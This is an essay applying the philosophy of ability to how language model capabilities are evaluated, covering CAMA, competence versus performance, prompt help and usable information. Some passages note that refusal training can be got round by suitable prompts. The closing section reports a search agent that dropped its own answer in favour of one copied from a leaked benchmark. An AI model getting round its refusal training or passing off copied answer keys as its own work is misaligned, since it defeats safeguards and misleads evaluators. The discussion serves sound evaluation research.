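The analysis also has to cover things that don't try. A lift is able to carry three thousand pounds without trying to. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that the person who loads the lift and presses the button does the trying. If we similarly count the user's attempts, we could talk about a language model's abilities without deciding whether the model tries to do anything.

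### Does the analysis assume what it explains?

In Kearl and Wallace's version of the candy example, Mari has the phobia, but her therapist has convinced her that she doesn't. As far as she knows, she could reach into the bowl, so she could reasonably decide to take a piece. On the subjective reading, taking the candy is therefore on her list. In the closest world in which she tries, she takes it, so the analysis implies that she can take it, even though she can't actually try.

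Describing her situation objectively would include the phobia and keep the candy off the list. Kearl and Wallace agree that this avoids the familiar counterexamples, but they argue that objective versions face others, and that avoiding those requires assuming that people are able to perform basic actions. A basic action is one that a person performs without having to do anything else, such as raising an arm. They make the same objection to an analysis that Lewis sketched in notes published after his death. On that analysis, a person can do *X* if some basic action would amount to doing *X* and no obstacle prevents it.

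Any analysis based on trying seems to face this problem. Trying to take a piece of candy involves doing something, such as reaching for it, so asking whether Mari can try is already asking whether she can act. If a condition on available actions correctly determines whether she can act, that condition is already most of a theory of ability, and the words "if she tried" add little. If it doesn't, the candy example is again a counterexample.

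How much this matters depends on what we want from the analysis. Mandelkern and colleagues say they aim to clarify ability sentences, not to reduce ability to something else. An account of meaning can use the notion of an available action without explaining it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal is incomplete as a theory of what an ability is, because it doesn't say what makes the candy available to one person and not to another. Mari's case is a problem for both projects, since it concerns whether a sentence is true.

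### Keeping possibility but restricting success

Schwarz thinks the possibility view can survive if we are stricter about what counts as doing something, as we already are in other cases. Tallulah's left arm is paralysed, so we say that she can't move it, although she could lift it with her right hand. We also don't say that Charley could play the piano before his first lesson, when he could only press the keys. In the same way, "Maisy can open the safe" is false on the stronger reading because there is no accessible world in which she opens it transparently.

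Schwarz gives a more exact definition, on which a person does *X* transparently if she does it as a result of a decision, or some other state of her will, that gives her good reason to believe she will do *X*, provided that *X* is under her control. Knowing at the time that she is doing it isn't enough. Suppose a brain scanner alerted Maisy whenever she was about to dial the right digits. She would then know that she was opening the safe, but only because of the alert, and we would still say that she can't open it.

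Schwarz uses two cases to explain why the presupposition added by "provided that" is needed. In the first, Dotty is in a room with one door, which she wrongly believes is locked. She can open it, even though deciding to open it wouldn't give her reason to expect success. But she knows that if opening the door is under her control, deciding to open it will work. In the second case, the room has three doors, only one of them is unlocked, and trying a locked door would lock the unlocked one too. Even if Dotty knew that she could get out, she wouldn't know which door to choose, so she can get out only by luck.

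Schwarz's account also has a causal element. When we consider what someone should do, he says, the accessible worlds are those that would result from some available change in her will, so what she can do depends on what her decisions would cause. This lets him say that a person with a severe phobia can't pick up a spider, because the necessary intention is unavailable to her. But he doesn't spell out what makes an intention available, so his account leaves open much the same question as the act conditional analysis.

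It does handle the card example well. In some worlds, you transparently draw a card that is red or black. The card in each of these worlds has a particular colour, but you had no reason to expect that colour when you decided to draw. You therefore transparently drew neither a red card nor a black one, so the third step of the argument fails.

Schwarz doesn't require a high rate of success, which may seem too generous. If a time traveller reliably informs a novice that her next throw will hit the bullseye, then on his account she can hit it, even on the stronger reading. On Romy Jaster's "success view", someone has the ability to do *X* only if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. That fits many lasting abilities well, but Schwarz points out that other abilities require success only under a few special conditions. Usain Bolt could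 run 100 metres in under ten seconds, though not after a meal or without his running gear.

### If she did it, was she able to do it?

Suppose Maisy guesses, and the safe opens. Schwarz admits that "Maisy wasn't able to open the safe, but she did open it" sounds contradictory. It seems that if someone did something, she was able to do it. This supports the possibility view and conflicts with Kenny's verdict on the darts player.

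The act conditional analysis can explain why claims about past ability seem different. Mandelkern and colleagues observe that once someone has done something, we almost always treat that action as having been available to her. So after Maisy has dialled 448-961-5237, we count dialling it as having been available. The world most like ours in which she tries it is our own, where the safe opens, so on this analysis she was able to open it. Before she dialled, we had no reason to count dialling those particular digits as available, and we couldn't truthfully have promised that she was able to open the safe.

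The distinction between specific and general ability reconciles this with the darts player. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve, because she has everything she needs to do it. When she is miles from any court, she loses the specific ability but keeps the general one. The hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye was able to hit it on that throw, but it doesn't follow that he can hit bullseyes in general. Kenny's remark that he can't repeat the feat is about his general ability.

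Mandelkern and colleagues analyse general ability in terms of specific ability. Someone has the general ability to do *X* if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, she has the specific ability to do it. The proportion varies with the task. The basketball player Stephen Curry may count as able to make a very hard shot if he makes it half the time. General ability doesn't guarantee specific ability. You may have the general ability to break a vase by dropping it, but you can't do so now if it is wrapped in bubble wrap that you can't remove.

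Other philosophers start from general ability and say that a specific ability is a general one plus something else, such as an opportunity. People who test language models usually have to reason in the other direction, from particular attempts to a general claim. One correct answer in a thousand attempts shows that the model was able to answer on that occasion, in the same sense that the darts player was able to hit the bullseye, but it is weak evidence for anything more general.

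General abilities also differ in how wide a range of conditions they cover. A tennis player who can serve only on a good court with little wind has a general ability of the kind the encyclopedia calls local. If a model translated accurately only when asked in English, its ability would be similar.

This leaves the dispute about luck partly unsettled. The encyclopedia cites Alfred Mele's distinction between simple ability, which a person has whenever she does something, and intentional ability, which requires some control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so only in the simple sense. Schwarz's stronger reading also requires something like control, even on a single occasion, so on that reading the darts player wasn't able to hit the bullseye when he hit it. Schwarz then has to explain separately why saying so sounds wrong, and he discusses several explanations without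 choosing between them. The encyclopedia notes that Mandelkern has since objected to the idea that there is a controlled sense of ability at all.

### Maisy before and after she gets the combination

Now suppose someone hands Maisy a slip of paper with the combination on it, and she reads it. Her fingers and the safe haven't changed. The table shows whether, on each account, she can open the safe if she has one attempt. The rows for the act conditional analysis apply what Mandelkern and colleagues say about Lizzie's buttons to Maisy's case.

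| Account | Before she reads the combination | After she reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility with the facts | She can | She can |
| Conditional analysis | She can't, unless her guess would happen to be right | She can |
| Act conditional analysis, subjective reading | Not determinately true that she can | She can |
| Act conditional analysis, objective reading | She can | She can |
| Jaster's success view | She can't, because she would almost always fail | She can |
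| Schwarz's effective reading | She can | She can |
| Schwarz's transparent reading | She can't | She can |

On some accounts, she could open the safe all along, because the action that opens it counts whether or not she could have found it. On the others, she gains the ability by reading ten digits.

She may not need to read the combination first. If she knows it is written on the slip, she can decide to unfold the slip and dial the combination. That decision gives her good reason to believe the safe will open, so on Schwarz's stronger reading she can open it while the slip is still folded in her hand. If someone has put the slip in her coat pocket without telling her, she has no such reason and can't open the safe, although the combination is within reach. She could open it as soon as someone told her what was in her pocket.

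## How has the philosophy of ability been applied to language models?

A language model might print Maisy's combination by chance, just as Maisy might dial it. Nobody who tests models would report that as a capability, so testers must mean more by the word than possible success. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) suggest that practitioners think a model can do *X* if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does *X*. Background conditions are everything in a test other than the model and the question, such as the wording of the prompt and the way the software picks tokens. This view is a version of Lewis's and Kratzer's compatibility rule that also requires reliability.

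Harding and Sharadin think it is still too generous. They add a condition about trying, as the conditional analysis does for people, but they don't assume that models are agents. Similarly, we can say what a lift can carry without treating it as an agent.

To claim that a model has a capability, we also have to decide what counts as success. In Harding and Sharadin's running example, testing whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries requires choosing some vases and a rule for marking his answers. His success with Yuan dynasty vases would be evidence only if the two kinds were similar enough. A benchmark fixes these choices once so that many researchers can use them, but they may not suit a particular use. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, a test on reviews of every kind of film could mislead. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat benchmarks as evidence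 of a capability, not as part of its definition.

### Where does the model end?

To apply the practitioners' view, we need to know which parts of a test belong to the model. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as the trained network alone, so the tokenizer, sampling procedure, system prompt and any content filters or connected tools are background conditions.

They regard this boundary as largely a convention, justified by how evaluators work. It makes sense to count a feature as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations of that model, and as a background condition if evaluators vary it. Even the tokenizer is a background condition by this test, because researchers have improved scores on the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, by changing how the text is split into tokens.

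Harding and Sharadin infer that an especially complex harness, such as one that chains many calls to a language model, may amount to a change of architecture and so create a new model. This doesn't obviously follow from their rule, because a harness can be complex and still change from one test to the next, which would make it a background condition under the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) simply treats any scaffolding as an addition to the system. If a new harness doubles a score, we can say that the same model did better in new conditions or that we tested a different model, depending on which view we take. Readers need to know which description the evaluator is using.

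### Luck, poor conditions and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for an account of model capabilities. The first is reliability. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with equal chances for every token in its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of giving any answer a real model gives. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular ten-token answer would be one in 10⁵⁰. If one possible success were enough to show a capability, UNIFORM could do everything any language model can do. For harmful outputs such as hate speech, though, even a single success may be a concern.

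An account must also separate competence from performance, a distinction from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Kevin may do badly at spotting forgeries in dim light, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed when the prompt includes solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. Harding and Sharadin say that in such cases the model's capability is the same and only the method of eliciting it has changed.

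The practitioners' view already meets these two requirements, because it requires reliable success but only in some conditions. It fails the third, which is that success by coincidence shouldn't count. Kevin might mark every vase correctly because he has memorised the labels, or because he is sorting the vases by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, if a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57, its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

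That prompt works only for pairs of numbers that add up to 57. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function that turns questions into inputs, so a tester could put the correct sum into each prompt. The model would then be right every time, so on the practitioners' view any model that can copy a number would count as able to add.

Real tests have the same problem. Harding and Sharadin cite research on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples in which the rules gave wrong answers. In another case, GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

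### The conditional analysis of model abilities

The proposal that Harding and Sharadin make is the conditional analysis of model abilities, or CAMA. Once we have settled what counts as doing *X*:

*A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X.*

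They call an output of this kind "trying" for convenience, and their account doesn't depend on whether it really is trying. The output doesn't have to be correct, since a model can try to add two numbers and get the sum wrong.

It may help to restate this in terms of rates. The practitioners' view looks at how often the model succeeds, but CAMA looks at how often it succeeds *when it tries*:

*P*(success) = *P*(attempt) × *P*(success | attempt) + *P*(success without an attempt)

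CAMA uses only the factor *P*(success | attempt). Copying the sum from the prompt belongs to the last term, which CAMA ignores.

To find out which outputs are attempts, Harding and Sharadin rely on the idea that a good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different. They offer a behavioural test with two conditions:

- The output changes when the tester makes a change to the input that is relevant to *X*.
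- The output stays the same when the tester makes an irrelevant change.

A change is relevant if it alters the question itself, and irrelevant if it alters the input without changing the question, for example by rephrasing it. The table shows the results we would expect from applying the test to three prompts that contain the sum 23 + 34, supposing that each produces the answer 57.

| Prompt | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Is it an attempt to add? |
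|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| An instruction to output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | No, because a relevant change has no effect |
| An instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 | Some number from 50 to 60 | Probably a different number | No, because an irrelevant change has an effect |

The tester can also check the rival explanation that the model is just repeating the number in the instruction. If it is, changing that number to 61 should change the output to 61, and replacing "output" with "say" should make no difference.

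To test the first condition, the tester should choose changes to the question that alter the correct answer. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes the question but not the sum, so a model that adds perfectly would give the same output and seem to fail.

### The protocol in five steps

Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Decide what counts as doing *X*, and generate many questions.
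2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps for each set.
3. Run every question through the model.
4. Apply a test for attempts, fixed in advance, to each output. Discard the outputs that were not attempts.
5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions, it can do *X*. If there is none, it can't.

Suppose we use the protocol to test whether a model can add two-digit numbers (the figures here are invented). We write 200 sums and choose two sets of conditions: a plain question, and a prompt that already contains the correct sum and tells the model to repeat it. In the second set, all 200 answers are correct, but the output stays the same when we change a number in the question and leave the instruction alone, so we discard every answer. In the first set, 190 outputs pass as attempts and 186 of these are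 correct, a success rate of 98 percent, so we conclude that the model can add two-digit numbers. Without step 4, the prompt that gives away the answers would have looked like the better way to measure addition.

Fixing the test in advance matters because an evaluator who has seen the answers might dismiss the wrong ones as non-attempts. The negative verdict in step 5 is less secure than the positive one because, under CAMA, it requires that *no* conditions would produce reliable success, and an evaluator can try only some of them.

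### Filters, refusals and prompts

Commercial models often come with a content filter that blocks harmful outputs before the user sees them. Harding and Sharadin say that a model with a perfect filter would keep its general ability to produce harmful text but couldn't do so in that deployment. They compare this with the vase in bubble wrap. Conversely, if Kevin has memorised a stock of vases and an auctioneer shows him only those, he can detect forgeries in that job without having the general ability.

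The distinction between attempting and succeeding also separates the effects of different prompts. On their account, solved examples mainly help the model "pin down" which task to attempt, which raises *P*(attempt). Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes success more likely once the model is attempting the task, which raises *P*(success | attempt).

Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards outputs that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly reduces how often a model attempts a task, without changing how often its attempts succeed. It changes the weights only slightly compared with earlier training, and suitable prompts can get round it. A model that seldom produces hate speech may therefore still be able to produce it. Harding and Sharadin also think it makes sense to report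 a model's propensity to attempt a task alongside its ability to do it.

A harder case for CAMA is training so effective that the model never attempts the harmful task, whatever the prompt. Most of us would say that the training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so CAMA might imply that it still has the ability. The person with the phobia of red candy raised the same problem for the conditional analysis of human ability. Harding and Sharadin concede the problem, but they aren't sure that the conditional has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little for such a model.

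UNIFORM raises a related difficulty. Its outputs change at random when we rephrase a question, so step 4 discards practically all of them and leaves nothing to count in step 5. If we read the conditional as logicians often do, it is true whenever there are no attempts, so UNIFORM counts as able to do anything. Harding and Sharadin clearly don't want that result, but to avoid it the protocol needs a minimum number of attempts, which they don't specify.

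They do offer an amendment based on the act conditional analysis, which requires that some practically available action lead to success. For a model that produces text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. A model perfectly trained to refuse would have practically no chance of writing hate speech, so we could say that it has lost the ability. But this makes ability depend again on how often the model attempts the task, which CAMA had treated as a separate matter. A model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 is also unlikely to attempt the task. One reply is to require a reasonable chance of an attempt in at least one set of conditions. A model with ordinary, imperfect refusal training would then keep the ability as long as some prompt got round that training.

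### What discarding answers can hide

Suppose, in another invented test, that a model receives 200 easy mathematics problems and 800 hard ones. It attempts only the easy ones and gets 190 right. For each hard problem, it replies only that the problem is interesting. The model scores 19 percent if we count every problem and 95 percent if we count only those it attempted. It would be misleading to say that the model can solve the problems in this test.

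Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this. They say the evidence is stronger when the model tries on more questions, and they warn against claims about a whole domain when it tries on only a narrow range. Evaluators can follow this advice by reporting how many answers they discarded and what those answers were about. The results of the invented test support the claim that the model can solve the easy problems, but they don't settle whether it could solve the hard ones.

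The behavioural test can also mistake a failed attempt for no attempt. Suppose a model does its best on sums of eight-digit numbers but makes careless errors, and gives a different wrong answer when we replace "+" with "plus". It has failed the second condition, so we discard the answer, even though it should count against the model. We would keep its errors only if they stayed the same under rephrasing. As the sums get harder, the test could discard more failures like this.

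Harding and Sharadin can reply that their definition depends on the best explanation of an output, and that the behavioural test is only one way to find it. If an answer is wrong in a single digit, as it would be after a missed carry, a failed addition explains it much better than random output does. They also suggest looking inside the model at how it represents the input and what it computes. Either approach would help, but step 4 would then require more judgement, or more access to the model, than making two changes to a prompt.

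Harding and Sharadin define a change as irrelevant if it does not change the question itself. They give translation as an example of a task that leaves little room for such changes, since changing the sentence normally changes the right translation. But a tester could keep the sentence and reword the instruction, replacing "Translate this into French" with "Give the French for this". Open-ended tasks are more difficult because a model that writes a poem twice will seldom produce the same words, so the tester needs to decide when two poems count as the same output.

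No behavioural test can distinguish two capabilities that lead to the same behaviour in every condition. Harding and Sharadin give the example of understanding language and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. If these never led to different outputs, changing the prompt couldn't show which one a model had.

### Why a competent model may fail

CAMA allows for failure in bad conditions but doesn't specify which conditions are bad. Psychologists have more experience with this question. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) describes how infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at objects that float without support, as though surprised. The infants expect things to fall, but poor control of their hands limits their performance.

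Removing such a limit can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone considers this better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak is.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Psychologists often define it as knowledge, but that might seem to treat a model too much like a person. A model may fail to meet the standard because of auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure outside the competence under test. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of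 auxiliary factor.

Task demands are whatever a test requires beyond the competence it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank, for instance, tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They asked the model which sentence was better, and separately checked which one it gave the higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because it doesn't require an explicit judgement about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model can keep track of someone's false belief. A base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, may fail to answer in the required format but still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations.

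Computational bottlenecks limit how much processing a model can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state repeatedly without generating text. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after few rounds of processing, but favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

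The third factor is interference inside the network. A small model in training may already contain a general method for modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), but answers it memorised earlier still interfere with its output. Later training removes these memorised answers.

Millière and Rathkopf's view can conflict with CAMA on this last factor. They would say the model has the competence, because the general method is in place. But if the interference persists with every prompt and every setting, there are no background conditions in which the model reliably adds when it tries, so on CAMA it can't add. Removing the interference would require changing the weights, and Harding and Sharadin count a model with changed weights as a new model. CAMA's verdict seems more helpful for someone deciding whether to use the model, while a researcher who wants to know what the network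 has learned has reason to prefer Millière and Rathkopf's.

It isn't always clear whether a demand is auxiliary or part of the task. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human scores on letter puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lack a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf think that counting could explain the gap. To decide whether a demand is auxiliary, they ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes. Answering that would require evidence from inside the models.

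They also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which is requiring a model to succeed in the way a person would. A model that has learned a general method of addition is competent even if no human adds that way, but a giant table of memorised sums would not be enough, because it wouldn't cover new cases. This fits the non-coincidence requirement, which excludes BERT's shortcuts because they fail on some examples, not because they are unlike human reasoning.

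*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) observes that a comparison is unfair if it requires near-perfect scores from models but ignores human mistakes. It would be fairer to discount some errors for both, or to count them for both under matched conditions, than to compare a model's actual answers with those of an idealised speaker.

### Should every model get the same conditions?

Harding and Sharadin propose comparing models' capabilities by finding the conditions in which each model does best. They think it is unfair to compare scores on the same prompt. Models differ in architecture and training, so we should expect the same prompt to hinder one more than another.

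Comparisons between species follow a similar principle. Firestone notes that psychologists studying how rewards affect learning give rodents water or cocaine, children stickers and adults money. Giving them all money would look equal but would test different things. He also describes a machine-vision study in which people could recognise an object in a small patch of a picture until the patch shrank to a critical size, when their accuracy suddenly dropped. The accuracy of image-recognition networks fell gradually, which suggested a deep difference between networks and people. But the researchers had chosen the patches for people. When other researchers chose patches for the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped suddenly too.

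Test conditions that look equal can also be unequal in practice. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given only the task. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

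HELM, a large project for comparing language models, uses the same prompting strategies for all of them. Its developers acknowledge that tailored prompts would give better results and might change the ranking, but they treat prompts as part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a user can do with a model is a separate question from what the model can do. Comparisons with standard prompts and with tailored ones are both legitimate. HELM's approach suits a company that will use one standard prompt for every model, but showing that one model is more capable than another requires testing each under conditions tailored to it.

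An evaluator could tailor a prompt until it contains the answers. According to Harding and Sharadin, the conditional in CAMA prevents this, because outputs that merely repeat the prompt aren't attempts. This protection depends on how good the test for attempts is. They acknowledge that memorised answers are especially hard to detect when a developer keeps the training data private.

Sometimes a difference between people and machines remains after every reasonable adjustment. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that easily learned to judge whether one shape was inside another but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people found trivial. Limits on what the networks could see couldn't explain the gap, and they had the right labels available, so he concludes that it probably reflected a real difference in competence. The reasoning would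 have to be repeated for newer networks.

### Other definitions from 2025 and 2026

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the idea that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Other researchers have defined capability without reference to trying.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and avoids attributing intent to models. This makes capability easy to observe, but the protocol has to rule out prompts that supply the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defines capability by a threshold on the probability of success, which has a similar limitation. The threshold excludes lucky guesses, but it doesn't exclude a model that copies the answer from the prompt, because that model succeeds almost every time.

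*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages performance over a range of questions and prompts. It counts a capability as present if the average stays well above a baseline and small rewordings make little difference. Suppose a model scores 95 percent with one prompt and 5 percent with each of nine others. On CAMA, the model has the capability if its successes with the first prompt are genuine attempts. On the averaging test with a baseline of 20 percent, the capability would not count as present, because the model's average over the ten prompts is only 14 percent. It could still count as "latent", meaning that prompting or steering can bring it out without further training. The best prompt is more informative than the average about what a determined user could get, though the average is more informative about what an ordinary user will get.

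*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a possible solution to the problem of the missing hard questions. It treats a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success. Evaluators rate how demanding each question is, then plot the success rate against demand. If a model attempted only easy questions, the plot would have no points at the demanding end, so the gap would be visible even if the model's average score was high. Evaluators would estimate propensities separately from capabilities.

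*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, offers another way to separate a capability from obstacles to it. Some tasks depend on the results of others, called prerequisites. The paper calls a model's success rate without help its "natural" capability, and its success rate when given the correct prerequisite results its "intrinsic" capability. A third rate, measured when the model is given false results, shows how much they mislead it. Suppose a model has to read two profits from a bar chart and calculate the growth. It succeeds 40 percent of the time without help and 90 percent when the tester supplies both profits (invented figures again). Its main weakness is probably reading the chart. The 90 percent measures how well it calculates growth from known profits, so it would be a mistake to report it as the model's success rate on charts.

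## When does success come from the context and not from the model?

If testers may use any prompt, they can make almost any model "able" to do a task by including the answer in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test catches crude cases, such as a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question. But a prompt can also help without giving the whole answer, and a tool can do the difficult part of a task while the model does the rest. In such cases the model's output changes with the question, as it should, but it is still unclear how much of the success is due to the model.

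### Answers, methods and tools

In a made-up test, a tester asks a model for the two prime factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97. The model fails without help, so the tester offers one of the following:

- **The answer.** The prompt includes "8,051 = 83 × 97", and the model only has to copy it.
- **A method.** The prompt suggests looking for a square number that exceeds 8,051 by another square. The model has to find that 90² is 8,100, that the difference is 49, or 7², and that 90² − 7² equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).
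- **A tool.** The model can call a program that factorises numbers. It has to write a valid call and report the result.

If the prompt contains the answer, success shows that the model can copy. If the prompt contains the method, success shows that the model can carry out a procedure it may not have been able to think of. If the model has a factorising program, success shows that it can use the program, which is worth knowing but isn't evidence that it can factorise numbers itself.

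There is no sharp line between these kinds of help. The hint "8,051 = 90² − 7²" leaves only a line of algebra, so it is nearly an answer. With a calculator that only multiplies, the model still has to choose which numbers to try. An evaluator who reports that a model succeeded "with hints" or "with tools" therefore also needs to say which step was difficult and whether the model carried it out. In the accounts test, a model given a calculator from the beginning would still have to do the difficult step, which is finding the two profits.

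### Controls

The simplest control is to remove the hint and run the test several more times. If the model still finds the factors, it didn't need the hint. If it fails every time, its earlier success depended on the hint, though the model's own ability may also have contributed.

A tester can also replace the help with something false, such as "8,051 = 73 × 107". A model that repeats this was copying, or at least wasn't checking, because 73 × 107 is 7,811. If the model notices the error and finds the right factors, it has shown that it can do the task even when given a wrong answer. Repeating the false answer is harder to interpret, because developers train models to take users' information seriously, and a model might accept a false answer to a question it could have solved alone.

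Another control is to give the same prompt to a much weaker model. If the weaker model does just as well, the task has become so easy that success is little evidence of the stronger model's capability. If only the stronger model can use the method in the prompt, the difference must come from the models, since both had the same text. We can only learn from the weaker model's failure if it can read the prompt and answer in the right format.

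Finally, the tester can write one help text for all the questions and limit its length. An answer key for 1,000 questions with four equally likely options needs two bits per question, or 2,000 bits. A text of 100 characters, at eight bits each, holds at most 800 bits. If a model scores 25 percent without the text, as it would by guessing, and nearly 100 percent with it, the text can't contain the whole answer key. The limit doesn't help when the tester writes separate help for each question, because a full answer such as "83 × 97" can be only seven characters long.

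### Usable information

Information theory can measure how much a prompt helps a model, but Claude Shannon's standard measure gives odd results because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer can already work out the factors of 8,051, so adding "83 × 97" to the prompt contributes no information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, these are highly informative about the opponent's plans, even if nobody can decrypt them.

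Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to whoever has to use it. Let *Y* be the answer and *X* the text that might help. The user is represented by a predictive family *V*, the set of predictors available to that user. Each predictor *f* takes a text *x*, or no text (∅), and assigns a probability to every possible answer *y*. The definitions are:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*)]

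*H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[∅](*y*)]

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

The term −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) measures how far the predictor was from certainty about the correct answer. It is 0 bits if the predictor gave that answer a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave 1/2, and 2 bits if it gave 1/4. E averages this term over many cases, and "inf" is the lowest average that any predictor in the family *V* can reach. The usable information *I*ᵥ is the amount by which the text lowers this average. If *V* contains every possible function, *I*ᵥ equals Shannon's mutual information.

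*Mecha-nudges for Machines* also describes a pointwise version, which compares the two scores for one case, so we can use it for a single document. Suppose, in another made-up example, that a document in Hungarian names which of four candidate firms won a contract. Model A reads Hungarian well and model B can't read it. Without the document, each model gives the correct firm a probability of 1/4, so each starts at two bits.

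| What the model receives | A's probability for the correct firm | Usable information for A | B's probability for the correct firm | Usable information for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document in Hungarian | 0.9 | 1.85 bits | 0.25 | 0 bits |
| An English translation | 0.9 | 1.85 bits | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| An outdated Hungarian document that names another firm | 0.0625 | −2 bits | 0.25 | 0 bits |

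The same document gives A 1.85 bits of usable information and B none. Translating it adds no facts but creates one bit of usable information for B. This would be impossible under Shannon's measure, because processing a text can never increase the information it carries about something else. Xu and colleagues accept that computation can create usable information, and cite decryption as an example. If B had a translation program as a tool, the one bit would measure the program's contribution.

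The last row of the table is negative because A would have done better without the document. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the pointwise version can be negative. The average that Xu and colleagues define can't be, because they require every predictive family to include the option of ignoring the text. An experiment with search agents, described below, suggests that real models don't always use that option.

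Usable information also has a conditional form, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information usable beyond another variable. A tester could use it to measure how much a hint adds once the model has the question. If the task is to factor 8,051, a hint that gives the full answer would add a lot for almost any model, while a hint that gives the method would add a lot only for a model that can square and subtract. A high figure from one model could come from either kind of hint, so the tester still needs to compare a strong model with a weak one.

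### When the tool always comes with the model

Someone might object that it often doesn't matter whether success comes from the model or from its context. A company that sells a support assistant with a search index has little reason to care how the model would do without the index. Its customers use the combined system, so that system's success is what matters. We still say that a surveyor can measure a distance, even though her laser does the measuring. If every deployed copy of a model comes with a factorising program, testing the model without the program would test a product that nobody uses.

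We think this objection is right about the claims it covers. "The assistant can factorise four-digit numbers" is true and useful as long as readers understand it as a claim about the assistant. The controls are still useful in practice, because a weaker and cheaper model might do equally well with the same program.

The objection applies only to some kinds of help. A factorising program will also work on new numbers, but a benchmark's answer key won't help with a customer's next question. Web search may well be available in deployment, but a page that answers the user's exact question usually won't be. Someone who cares only about the combined system therefore has good reason to count success with search but not with a leaked answer key.

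### Answers that agents find on the web

When testers give an agent a web browser, they no longer choose what help the agent gets, and the test conditions change as pages appear and disappear. Many benchmarks are also on the web. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks and logged the address of every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if an address pointed to a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

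This happened for about 3.4 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from over a hundred fields. The rate was about 1 percent for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and between 1.9 and 4.2 percent for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one log, the agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the exam, and gave that one instead.

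On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent's accuracy was over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the others, and another's was 20 points higher. Because the contaminated questions might have been easier, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. The rerun also showed an effect on GPQA for one agent that had not appeared in the comparison between groups of questions.

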